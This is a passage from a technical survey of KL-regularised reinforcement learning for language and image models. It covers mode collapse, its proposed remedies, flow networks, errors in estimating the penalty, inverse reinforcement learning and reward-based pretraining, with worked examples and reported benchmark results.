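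The pass rate of the tilted distribution depends on the reference model as well as on $\rho$. Dymetman calculates that a target pass rate of 0.9 needs $\rho = 0.23$ if the reference passes 10% of the time and $\rho = 0.45$ if it passes half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the pass rate and calculating $\rho$ from it, which requires an estimate of how often the reference passes. As $\rho$ goes to 0, the tilted distribution again approaches the success-conditioned one, which here is the reference model with its failures removed.

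### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior. The pretrained model is the prior, $e^{r/\rho}$ is the evidence from the reward, and training approximates the posterior. In this interpretation, the penalty makes the problem one of inference, whereas developers had usually presented it as a practical safeguard.

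Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed because, without it, the policy with the highest expected reward produces the same text every time if one text has the highest reward. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not help, because a language model that can write only one text is useless for most purposes, even if that text really is the best one. For translation, where a single best output might seem enough, they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. They add that methods which fit a target by forward KL, and so do not maximise reward, get results comparable to those of penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that the penalised method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

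The Bayesian reading treats the reward as evidence, which is a weak point because nobody observes anything when a program computes a reward, and the developer chooses through $\rho$ how much the reward counts. As in repeated EM, a developer who takes the trained model as the new reference and trains again with the same reward tilts the original model twice, by $e^{2r/\rho}$ in all, although a Bayesian should not become more confident after receiving the same evidence a second time.

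Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives little help in choosing such settings. They also say that it does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilted distribution does produce this relation if rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting then raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\rho$ and gives a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\rho^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

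Their argument is most useful for separating which distribution a developer wants from how well training approximates it. If a model's outputs lose variety, the target distribution may be poor, or training may have approximated it poorly.

### What the target does to equally good answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. Dividing the tilted probabilities of two answers removes $Z$:

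$$\log\frac{t_\rho(y_1)}{t_\rho(y_2)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\rho}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero. In the three-answer example, B therefore stays five times as likely as C at every temperature.

But if one answer's reward is even slightly higher, a low temperature greatly increases that answer's odds. GX-Chen and colleagues give $\rho = 0.001$ as a common setting. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, so the target puts nearly all its probability on a single answer.

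Swapping the penalty for its forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$, does not help. People often expect forward KL to preserve variety. Here, though, the target of the penalty is the reference, and the optimum of the whole objective is

$$\frac{\rho\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their old odds.

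| $\rho$ | Reverse penalty (A, B, C) | Forward penalty (A, B, C) | Reverse penalty with MARA (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46, 0.45, 0.09 | 0.45, 0.46, 0.09 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.08, 0.77, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.68, 0.14 | 0.05, 0.48, 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001, 0.83, 0.17 | 0.07, 0.78, 0.16 | 0.0001, 0.50, 0.50 |

The last column shows Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues. MARA picks an anchor $z$, the most likely answer under the reference among those in a batch whose reward exceeds a threshold. Every other answer $y$ above the threshold gets the reward $r(z) + \rho\,(\log p_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which exactly cancels the effect of its lower probability under the reference. At $\rho = 0.1$, C's reward rises from 1 to 1.16 and B's stays at 1.

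In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received full reward for printing either 1 or 2. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often and still formatted them correctly.

The advantage was smaller in realistic tasks. On open-ended chat, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with MARA and a forward penalty scored 1.60 on a reward model not used in its training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It gave 4.6 functionally distinct replies on average, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, but the difference was less than two standard errors. All the trained models had less semantic variety than the untrained one. In a drug-design task, the number of distinct high-reward molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834.

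Whether a ratio of five to one counts as mode collapse depends on why we want variety. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) takes the pretrained model with its wrong answers removed as the ideal target, because this distribution is always right and otherwise as close to the pretrained model as possible. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be about equally likely. Taken literally, that is a strange goal for long texts, because a proof padded with irrelevant remarks is still correct, and there are vastly more padded proofs than short ones. A uniform distribution over correct texts would therefore consist almost entirely of padded ones. MARA avoids this in practice because it only adjusts answers that the model already produces.

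### How training loses the reference's variety

The target cannot explain all of the collapse in the test with 1 and 2. It preserves the reference's odds, which is consistent with most of the collapsed runs settling on 1, the answer to which the untrained model gave the higher probability. But it does not explain why the other collapsed runs evidently settled on 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find a cause in the gradient of expected reward. If each outcome has its own score, gradient ascent changes the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ at the rate

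$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - J) - p_j\,(r_j - J),$$

where $J$ is the current expected reward. With equal rewards above $J$, the more probable outcome gets the larger push, so its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. With equal rewards it is slower, because the push shrinks as the failure rate does. Solving the equation for the three-answer model gives odds between B and C of 19 to 1 when the failure rate has fallen from 70% to 10%, 60 to 1 at 1%, and about 190 to 1 at 0.1%. No sampling noise enters this calculation. Fitting the model completely to the reward teacher would have kept the odds at five to one and reached the same expected reward.

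The equation holds only when the objective is plain expected reward, although Sinha and colleagues say it also holds under KL regularisation. The penalty adds a term that pulls the odds back towards those of the reference. If the model has a free score for each answer, the optimum is the tilted distribution. The pull is weak at low temperature, and Dymetman reports that exact gradient ascent from the pretrained model collapses at small $\rho$ even when the model could represent the target.

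Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{r(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y),$$

which is the gradient of maximum likelihood on a data set where each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. The three-answer model would end at (0, 0.5, 0.5). The factor $1/p_\theta$ is the one that Wu and colleagues removed from supervised fine-tuning to make training more stable, and it causes trouble here too. Sinha and colleagues estimate the probability from the outcome's frequency in a group of samples and put a floor under the estimate to limit the weight of rare outcomes.

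They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of acceptable answers. The figures are the percentages of those answers that each trained model found. FlowRL, one of the flow-network methods discussed below, aims to sample answers in proportion to their reward.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D reconstruction | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
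| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large but sensitive to the settings. On causal graphs, groups of four samples gave 17.6%, hardly better than GRPO. On one drug-design task, Sinha and colleagues' method found 1,478 good molecules and REINVENT, the standard method, found one within a budget of 5,000 evaluations. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and reward threshold, it needed about 1,430 evaluations to find a hundred. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, so the first comparison probably overstates the improvement. Sinha and colleagues' method also needs a task with several distinct acceptable outcomes. If the outcome is defined as a single right number, the method does not increase variety among the ways of reaching it.

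Random sampling causes a further loss of entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that an ideal reward step multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, but noise can upset this balance. If a model gives two correct answers with probability 0.5 each, and an update moves these to 0.6 and 0.4 in a random direction, the update favours neither answer on average, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the curvature of the entropy, entropy falls on average even when every answer earns the same reward. This also happens when every reward is $-1$, although training then pushes down the most common answers hardest.

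Their remedy applies the KL penalty only to the distribution among correct answers. In the three-answer example, removing A while keeping the odds between B and C unchanged gives a penalty of 1.204 under the ordinary method and zero under theirs. The model can then become more accurate without being penalized, but it is still penalized for losing variety among correct answers.

The last cause is a model that cannot represent the target. Dymetman built an example with texts of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a text is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chose the last token from the middle one alone, so it could not match the last token to the first directly. At $\rho = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\rho = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. The tilted distribution contains all nine correct texts, but the easiest way for this model to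 produce correct texts was to memorise one.

### Fitting the target by forward KL

Forward KL preserves more variety but less correctness. In Dymetman's example, the best forward KL fit to the correct texts kept much more of their variety than the reverse KL fit did, but its pass rate was only 0.39, against 0.35 for the untrained model. Neither direction of KL is satisfactory when the model is that limited.

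Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a family of divergences in between. Their target $p_*$ is the reference with its failures removed. A sampled answer gets a weight of

$$\left(\frac{p_*(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

with an upper limit to control the noise. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the entropy weight in the standard equation.) At $\alpha = 0$ the method minimises forward KL, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes REINFORCE.

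Suppose training has moved the three-answer model to (0.10, 0.855, 0.045), where B is 19 times as likely as C. The target is (0, 0.833, 0.167). At $\alpha = 0$, the weights for A, B and C are $-1$, $-0.03$ and $+2.70$, so the update mainly raises the probability of C. At $\alpha = 0.5$, C's weight falls to $+0.92$. Near $\alpha = 1$, B and C get equal weights again, so the update no longer moves their ratio toward the target. As with REINFORCE, no value of $\alpha$ helps when a batch contains no C.

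Computing $p_*$ requires the reference model's pass rate on each prompt, which Kruszewski and colleagues estimate by sampling. If all the training answers come from the reference model, the forward version reduces to rejection sampling with fine-tuning. Kruszewski and colleagues tested the family on theorem proving in Lean, where a program checks each proof and a user can tolerate many failed attempts. Low values of $\alpha$ gave the highest pass@256 of any method compared, and high values gave better pass@1, so $\alpha$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

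### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and aims to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. The name comes from picturing water that runs from a source through a network of partly built objects. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) states that following the flow samples objects in proportion to reward if as much flows out of every partly built object as flows in, and the amount reaching each finished object equals its reward. Researchers have used the idea to design molecules and fine-tune image generators.

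A text has only one construction path, so one popular training loss, trajectory balance, takes a simple form. With the reference model included, it is

$$\left(\log Z + \log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\rho}\right)^2.$$

It is zero for every text only if the model equals the tilted distribution. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) notes that this guarantee requires training samples that cover all valid paths.

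*FlowRL* (2025) brought this loss to long reasoning texts and trained a small additional network to predict $\log Z$ for each prompt. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so remains prone to collapse. The algebra supports the objection. The bracket is the logarithm of $p_\theta/t_\rho$, and the gradient of its square, averaged over the model's own samples, is

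$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{t_\rho(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = 2\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, t_\rho).$$

When a flow network for text is trained on its own samples, its average gradient is the same as that of reward with a KL penalty. The normaliser $\log Z$ acts as a baseline, so changing its value doesn't change the average update.

This also explains why FlowRL's average accuracy did not fall when *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced its learned normaliser with random numbers. Accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The learned normaliser also made training less stable, and in a published training log, 55 of FlowRL's 421 updates had gradients above a million. GFlowRL instead averages $r/\rho + \log p_{\text{ref}} - \log p_\theta$ over the group of answers already sampled for the prompt, and its gradients stayed as small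 as GRPO's. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above the FlowRL version, and the method remained stable on a model with 235 billion parameters.

These results measure accuracy and give little evidence of whether the model samples in proportion to reward. GFlowRL also divides the log-ratio of model to reference by the length of the answer, so that long answers don't dominate the loss. This makes the target much sharper. If all answers have $L$ tokens, the loss is zero when the model matches the target at temperature $\rho/L$. For answers of a thousand tokens, this target is close to the reference with its failed answers removed.

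### Errors in the penalty itself

The penalty is only as good as the reference it refers to. Robot learning often uses a reference that developers fit to expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood, and Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, show how this can fail. Their reference is a neural network that outputs a normal distribution over actions. Away from the demonstrations, where it ought to be unsure, its standard deviation $\sigma_0$ collapses towards zero. The KL divergence contains the term

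$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the average actions of the learner and the reference. If the two differ by 1, this is 50 for $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and 5,000 for $\sigma_0 = 0.01$. The gradient grows in the same way, and it pulls the learner hardest towards the reference exactly where the reference has no information. A lower limit on $\sigma_0$ would stop the explosion but would still not tell the learner where to trust the reference. Rudner and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and report much better results on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

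In language models, a different problem comes from estimating the penalty on sampled text. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimates. The first is the plain log-ratio $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ of each sampled token. The second, due to John Schulman, is $u - 1 - \log u$ with $u = p_{\text{ref}}/p_\theta$, which has the same average and less noise. Both estimate the divergence correctly, but an update needs its gradient, which has two parts. One comes from the change in each token's estimate, and the other from the change in which tokens the model samples. Adding the estimate to the loss computes only the first part, while subtracting it from the reward computes only the second.

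| Estimate | Where the program uses it | Average effect | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | reward | the intended reverse penalty | stable |
| Log-ratio | loss | none, only added noise | often unstable |
| Schulman's | reward | a biased penalty | partial or complete collapse |
| Schulman's | loss | a forward penalty on each token | stable |

The second row holds because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero, the same fact that justifies the REINFORCE baseline. A developer who uses this version may believe it applies a penalty when it does not. GRPO made the version in the last row popular, so many models described as trained with a reverse KL penalty were trained with a forward one.

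Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on mathematics problems to compare the two stable versions of the penalty. Putting the log-ratio in the reward worked better for both models. At $\rho = 0.05$, the relative improvement on mathematics was 6% for Qwen2.5 and 16% for Llama 3.1, and on university science questions it was 19% and 4%. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Both versions kept training from breaking down when the training answers came from an outdated copy of the model, as they do in large systems that generate and train in parallel.

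### Image generators and the starting noise

The identity also applies to models that generate images. A diffusion or flow model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. If each step also adds fresh noise, it has a probability, and the KL term penalises each change to the direction in which the pretrained model would have moved. Fine-tuning is then a stochastic control problem, where the aim is to steer a random process towards images with high reward, with a penalty for each push. Applied to whole paths from noise to image, the identity gives the reference's distribution over paths tilted by $e^{r/\rho}$.

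The controlled process can fail to reach the tilted distribution because training changes the steps but not the distribution of the starting noise. Suppose there are two equally likely starting points, the reference makes a good image from the first 50% of the time and from the second 10% of the time, and good images have reward 1 and the others 0. Overall, 30% of the images are good. At $\rho = 1$, the tilted distribution has 54% good images, partly because more of its images start from the first point. The controlled process still starts from each point half the time. It raises the success rates to 73% and 23%, for an average of 48%.

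*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) removes this bias by adding enough noise during generation that the finished image is independent of the starting point. Such a noise schedule is called memoryless. In the example, both starting points would then lead to a good image 30% of the time, and the controlled process would do so 54% of the time. The schedule is needed only for fine-tuning, and afterwards the model can generate images with less noise or none. The training method starts from the derivative of the reward at the finished image, carries it back along the path, and uses the result as a regression target for the change at each step.

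That requires a differentiable reward, which rules out a program that counts the objects in a picture. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) needs no derivative. It treats each noisy step as an action and applies GRPO to the whole sequence, so the image generator learns from scores alone, as a language model does. Its steps also begin from noise that training leaves unchanged, so adding a KL penalty produces the exact tilted distribution only if the steps add enough noise to make the final image independent of the starting noise.

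## Building rewards out of data, and data weights out of rewards

Most methods so far assume the reward comes from a checker, a simulator or a developer's formula. Often a developer has good examples but no rule for scoring new outputs. If data and reward are two forms of one experience function, tools made for one should also work on the other. A program could infer a reward from examples, or learn the weights of training examples as if they were an unknown reward. Researchers have done both, though some of the methods existed before anyone noticed the connection.

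### Inferring a reward from examples

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of good behaviour and looks for a reward that explains them. The maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, assumes that people produce an output $y$ with probability $p_r(y) = e^{r(y)}/Z$ and chooses $r$ to make the recordings as likely as possible. If the reward has parameters $\phi$, the gradient is

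$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}[\nabla_\phi r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_r}[\nabla_\phi r(y)].$$

It raises the reward of outputs in the data and lowers the reward of outputs that are likely under the current $r$. If the reward of each output can be set independently, $r$ becomes $\log d$ plus a constant, which is the data score in the standard equation. In the three-answer example, a policy that maximises this reward plus its own entropy answers in the proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while one that maximises the reward alone always answers C.

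For long outputs nobody can sample from $p_r$ directly, so practical methods train a generator $p_\theta$ alongside the reward. Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine showed in 2016 that this procedure can be written as a GAN. They give the GAN's classifier, called the discriminator, the form

$$D(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}/Z}{e^{r(y)}/Z + p_\theta(y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)} = r(y) - \log Z - \log p_\theta(y).$$

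A generator that maximises the average of the right-hand expression over its own outputs maximises reward plus entropy. The distribution $e^r/Z$ is also an energy-based model, which assigns each output an energy (here $-r$) and gives lower-energy outputs higher probability.

The best discriminator against the model $(0.70, 0.25, 0.05)$ gives A, B and C the scores $\log(d/p_\theta) = -1.25$, $0.18$ and $2.30$. All three go to zero as the generator approaches the data, so a GAN generator's training signal is a correction to the current model, whereas $r$ stays fixed.

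All three kinds of method existed before 2016, so the unified view came after them, but it did help to produce a later method. Hu and Xing describe how Yue Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the inverse reinforcement learning update to GANs. When they train the discriminator $f$, they weight each generated sample by $e^{f}$, so the most convincing fakes count the most. This made training more stable.

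### Choosing a reward by the likelihood it produces

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states the problem as two nested optimisations. The inner one trains a model to maximise a reward $r(\hat y, y)$ plus $\lambda$ times the model's entropy, where the reward compares a generated output $\hat y$ with a data point $y$. The outer one adjusts the reward so that the trained model maximises the likelihood of the data.

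With normal distributions the problem has an exact solution. Suppose that, for a given input, the data have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model has mean $m$ and variance $b$, and the reward is $-u(\hat y - y)^2$. Apart from constants, the inner objective is

$$-u\,\big[(m-\mu)^2 + b + \sigma^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log b.$$

It is highest at $m = \mu$ and $b = \lambda/(2u)$. The likelihood is highest when the model's variance equals the data's variance $\sigma^2$, so the best reward has $u = \lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, which means a smaller penalty for errors when the data are noisier. In several dimensions the scale becomes a matrix, $U = \frac{\lambda}{2}\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise.

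The scale $u$ strongly affects how well the model fits the data. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best $u$ is 0.0125. Leaving $u$ at 1 gives a model with variance 0.05 and an average negative log-likelihood of 39.4, compared with 2.1 at the best $u$. With the best $u$, the reward averaged over the data equals $\lambda$ times the log-density of the data plus a constant. Solving the two-level problem therefore gives the same score as inverse reinforcement learning, and the inner training minimises the reverse KL divergence to the data.

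Computing this reward requires the noise variance, which likelihood training would have estimated anyway. Benechehab and colleagues try two alternatives. One replaces the noise variance with the covariance of the targets in the data set, which overstates the noise because it includes the variation that the inputs explain. The other solves the outer problem numerically by differentiating through the solution of the inner one. On synthetic data, the numerical method started at $u = 1$ and ended close to the theoretical value.

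Their harder test was to predict the next state of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On one of its three data sets, the negative log-likelihood was 0.47 after likelihood training, 2.08 with the numerically learned reward and 5.28 with the unscaled distance as reward. Learning the scale helped considerably, but ordinary likelihood training still gave a much better likelihood, which is the quantity the outer problem maximises. Reward training gave less than half the squared error of likelihood training, with or without the learned scale (1.90 and 1.99, against 4.25).

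The covariance method was more accurate than likelihood training on two classification tasks, scoring 82.0% against 79.8% on one and 52.4% against 48.6% on the other. These margins are weak evidence that the covariance method is better, because always guessing the most common class is right about 78% and 50% of the time in the standard versions of these data sets.

With class labels, a distance-based reward can distinguish only right from wrong, so the only thing left to learn is a single scale. In the three-answer example, the inner optimum is proportional to $e^{k\,d(y)}$ for some constant $k$. The best choice of $k$ gives (0.21, 0.28, 0.51), which is close to the data shares but cannot equal them. Benechehab and colleagues acknowledge that their family of rewards is restrictive and leave language models to future work. The method came from research on nested optimisation and was described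 in terms of the shared objective only afterwards.

### Rewarding a correct guess of the next token

Ordinary text contains an answer key for a simple test, because the next token is already there. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have a model read the beginning of a passage, write out its reasoning and then predict what comes next. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

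If $d(x)$ is the true distribution of the next token and $p(x)$ is the model's distribution of guesses, the expected reward is $\sum_x d(x)\,p(x)$. This is the objective that the standard equation gives for data at $\beta = 1$. Suppose the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that guesses in those proportions earns 0.38 on average, while one that always guesses C earns 0.50. The method therefore trains the model to guess well, but not necessarily to estimate how likely each continuation is. Dong and colleagues evaluate accuracy, which does not reveal whether those estimates have become worse.

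They started from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that could already reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They first used a small model to remove the positions where the next token was easy to predict, then trained with GRPO on eight attempts at each remaining position.

| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
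| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The starting model was very bad at reasoning about a single token, so much of the training went into learning an unfamiliar task. The trained model also did better on later mathematics questions. After a further round of ordinary reinforcement learning it scored 58.3%, against 52.7% for the starting model, a difference of about eleven questions out of 200. A third model, which had continued standard next-token training on the same text, scored only 13.0%. Dong and colleagues list as limitations that they used only one model size, only mathematical text and a model that could already reason.

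### Rewarding a thought by the likelihood it adds

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, keep the log-likelihood and use it to score the reasoning. The model writes a thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$, and the thought earns

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\bar p_\phi$ is a slowly updated average of the model's own past versions, and it predicts the token without any thought. A thought that raises the probability of the true token from 0.05 to 0.20 gets a reward of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and one that halves it gets $-0.69$. The average reward over the data is the reduction in cross entropy from the thought. The average $\bar p_\phi$ is updated slowly because a baseline that followed the model exactly would push the reward towards zero, and the model would move too far from a frozen one.

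Only the tokens of the thought receive updates, and the program treats the reward as a constant. (The paper's introduction mentions ordinary likelihood updates in between, but its algorithm has none.) The thought is thus a hidden variable, and the text is the observation. The variational bound for the text is

$$\log p_\theta(x_t) \geq \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

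where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's own distribution of thoughts and the earlier text is left out of the notation. Setting $q = \pi_\theta$ removes the KL term and leaves the objective of RLP, up to the baseline. This is a valid but loose bound. If two equally likely thoughts give the true token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the bound is $-1.61$ and the log-likelihood is $-1.39$. EM would instead train on the two thoughts with weights 0.8 and 0.2, which makes the bound exact. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that their objective is a lower bound, but they arrive at it through information gain and not through a shared objective for data and reward.

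RLP raised the average score of Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter base model on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while continued next-token training on the same text raised it to 30.9. After identical further training, RLP scored 42.5 and continued next-token training 39.9. With matched computation, next-token training used 35 times as much text but scored 38.0, against 43.4 for RLP. Reinforcement pre-training scored 41.7 against 43.4 for RLP with equal input, and 35.7 against 42.9 with equal computation.

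An intermediate version of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron gained far more. After RLP on 250 million tokens, it scored 61.3, against 42.8 for the version that had continued pretraining. That gap probably overstates what the model learned. The comparison model scored 25.25% on GPQA, which is chance level on this four-choice science test, and further training cut RLP's lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. Part of the early gain must come from the habit of thinking before answering, which later training teaches anyway.

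The method's preferred settings use 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 33,000 generated tokens for one token of text. Because this takes so much compute, the experiments rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. Shorter thoughts worked much worse, with an average of 11.5 at a limit of 64 tokens, compared with 42.2 at 2,048.

Other papers change the prediction target, the reward or the form of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next segment of text instead of the next token. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) keeps next-token prediction but recasts it as a reward that has an adjustable factor for the correct token and suppresses wrong tokens according to their rank. It found that a model with precise predictions is a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than one with spread-out predictions.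 *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pre-training to models that run the text through the same layers several times instead of writing out their reasoning. A 2.6-billion-parameter model became 3.6 points more accurate on hard tokens while the average number of passes fell from 3.5 to 2.3.

### Plain likelihood training on the same text

The reward in these methods contains no information beyond the text itself, so they can only help by getting more out of the text than likelihood training does. The early comparisons used a weak version of likelihood training. A model that trains only on worked solutions without reasoning forgets how to write long reasoning, which would explain the 13.0% above. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) added the missing baseline, which is one stage of supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of 421,000 short worked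 solutions and 152,000 long reasoning texts.

Every method used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, but the reward-based methods began after that model had trained on the long reasoning texts. Every run ended with the same reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics problems. The scores are averages over six competition-mathematics benchmarks.

| Use of the short worked solutions | Score after final reinforcement learning |
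|---|---|
| None, long reasoning texts only | 59.0 |
| Supervised, before the long reasoning texts | 51.7 |
| Reward for the next token | 64.2 |
| Reward for the next sentence | 63.6 |
| Supervised, mixed with the long reasoning texts | 67.4 |

Both reward methods beat the model that never saw the solutions, so the rewards carried some useful information from them. Mixed supervised training gained more from the solutions, with less than a sixtieth of the computation. Before the final stage, it had by far the worst results, so a comparison at that point would have reversed the ranking.

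Tang and colleagues also examined what the model learned from the next-token reward. The entropy filter is meant to select tokens that require reasoning, but the model predicted nearly half of the selected tokens correctly without reasoning. During training, its thoughts became shorter and settled into a few templates that completed the nearby text. Interventions that kept the thoughts long and varied did not improve the final score, and adding a reward stage after mixed training left the results unchanged or slightly lower. The study covers one base model and mathematical text, and it did not test RLP, whose graded reward might behave differently.

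The reward in a pretraining objective can also come from outside the text. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer questions, grades the answers with a checker, and then updates the probability of each answer as if no question had come before it. This is likelihood training on the model's own text, with weights that can be negative. Raising the probability of correct answers eventually ruined the model. Briefly lowering the probability of wrong answers and then running normal reinforcement learning gave a 4-billion-parameter model an average of 57.5 on six benchmarks, against 55.8 for GRPO alone.

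### Learning the weights of training examples

The clearest case of a method that came out of the unified view turns a reward into data weights. The delta reward, which turns maximum likelihood into reward maximisation, gives every training example the same value. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Data Manipulation for Augmentation and Weighting*, replace that value with an adjustable number $\phi_i$ for each example $i$. The teacher gives example $i$ the weight $w_i = e^{\phi_i}/\sum_j e^{\phi_j}$, and the student step is weighted maximum likelihood.

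This turns the search for good weights into a search for a good reward, for which reinforcement learning already had an algorithm. Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh (2018) had trained a policy on the task's reward plus a learned extra reward, and then adjusted the extra reward so that the updated policy earned more of the task's reward. Hu and colleagues put the log-likelihood of a small, trusted validation set in the place of the task's reward. After a small training step, the gradient for each weight is proportional to

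$$w_i\Big(g_i \cdot g_{\text{val}} - \sum_j w_j\, g_j \cdot g_{\text{val}}\Big),$$

where $g_i$ is the likelihood gradient of example $i$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ is that of the validation set. An example gains weight if learning from it helps on the validation set more than learning from the average example does. Take the ten examples with 2 A, 3 B and 5 C, the model (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and a validation set that contains one B and one C. The expression in brackets is $-0.86$ for an A, $+0.09$ for a B and $+0.29$ for a C, so training gradually discards the wrong answers. The trusted examples do the work that a reward would do, and if they contained the same mistakes as the training data, the weights would preserve them.

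The same algorithm can learn how to alter examples. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier together with a language model that replaces a few words of a sentence with others that fit the sentence's label. With 40 training sentences per class on a five-class sentiment task, accuracy was 33.3% for the plain classifier, 35.9% when it also trained on the validation sentences, 36.5% with learned weights and 37.0% with learned alterations. The gains from learned weights and alterations over simply training on the validation sentences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was two to four points.

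Learned weights helped much more with unbalanced classes. With 20 examples of one class and 1,000 of the other, accuracy on a sentiment task rose from 54.9% to 75.1%. Learned alterations failed, with accuracy of about 50%, because the language model had learned from the unbalanced data.

Hu and colleagues state that they obtained the method by adapting a reward-learning algorithm to supervised learning. Mengye Ren and colleagues (2018) had already arrived at a similar method by deriving example weights from validation gradients, without reference to rewards. It scored 74.6% on the same unbalanced task. The unified view let Hu and colleagues use one algorithm for both weights and alterations, but the weights could also be found without it.

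### Curiosity and the choice of examples

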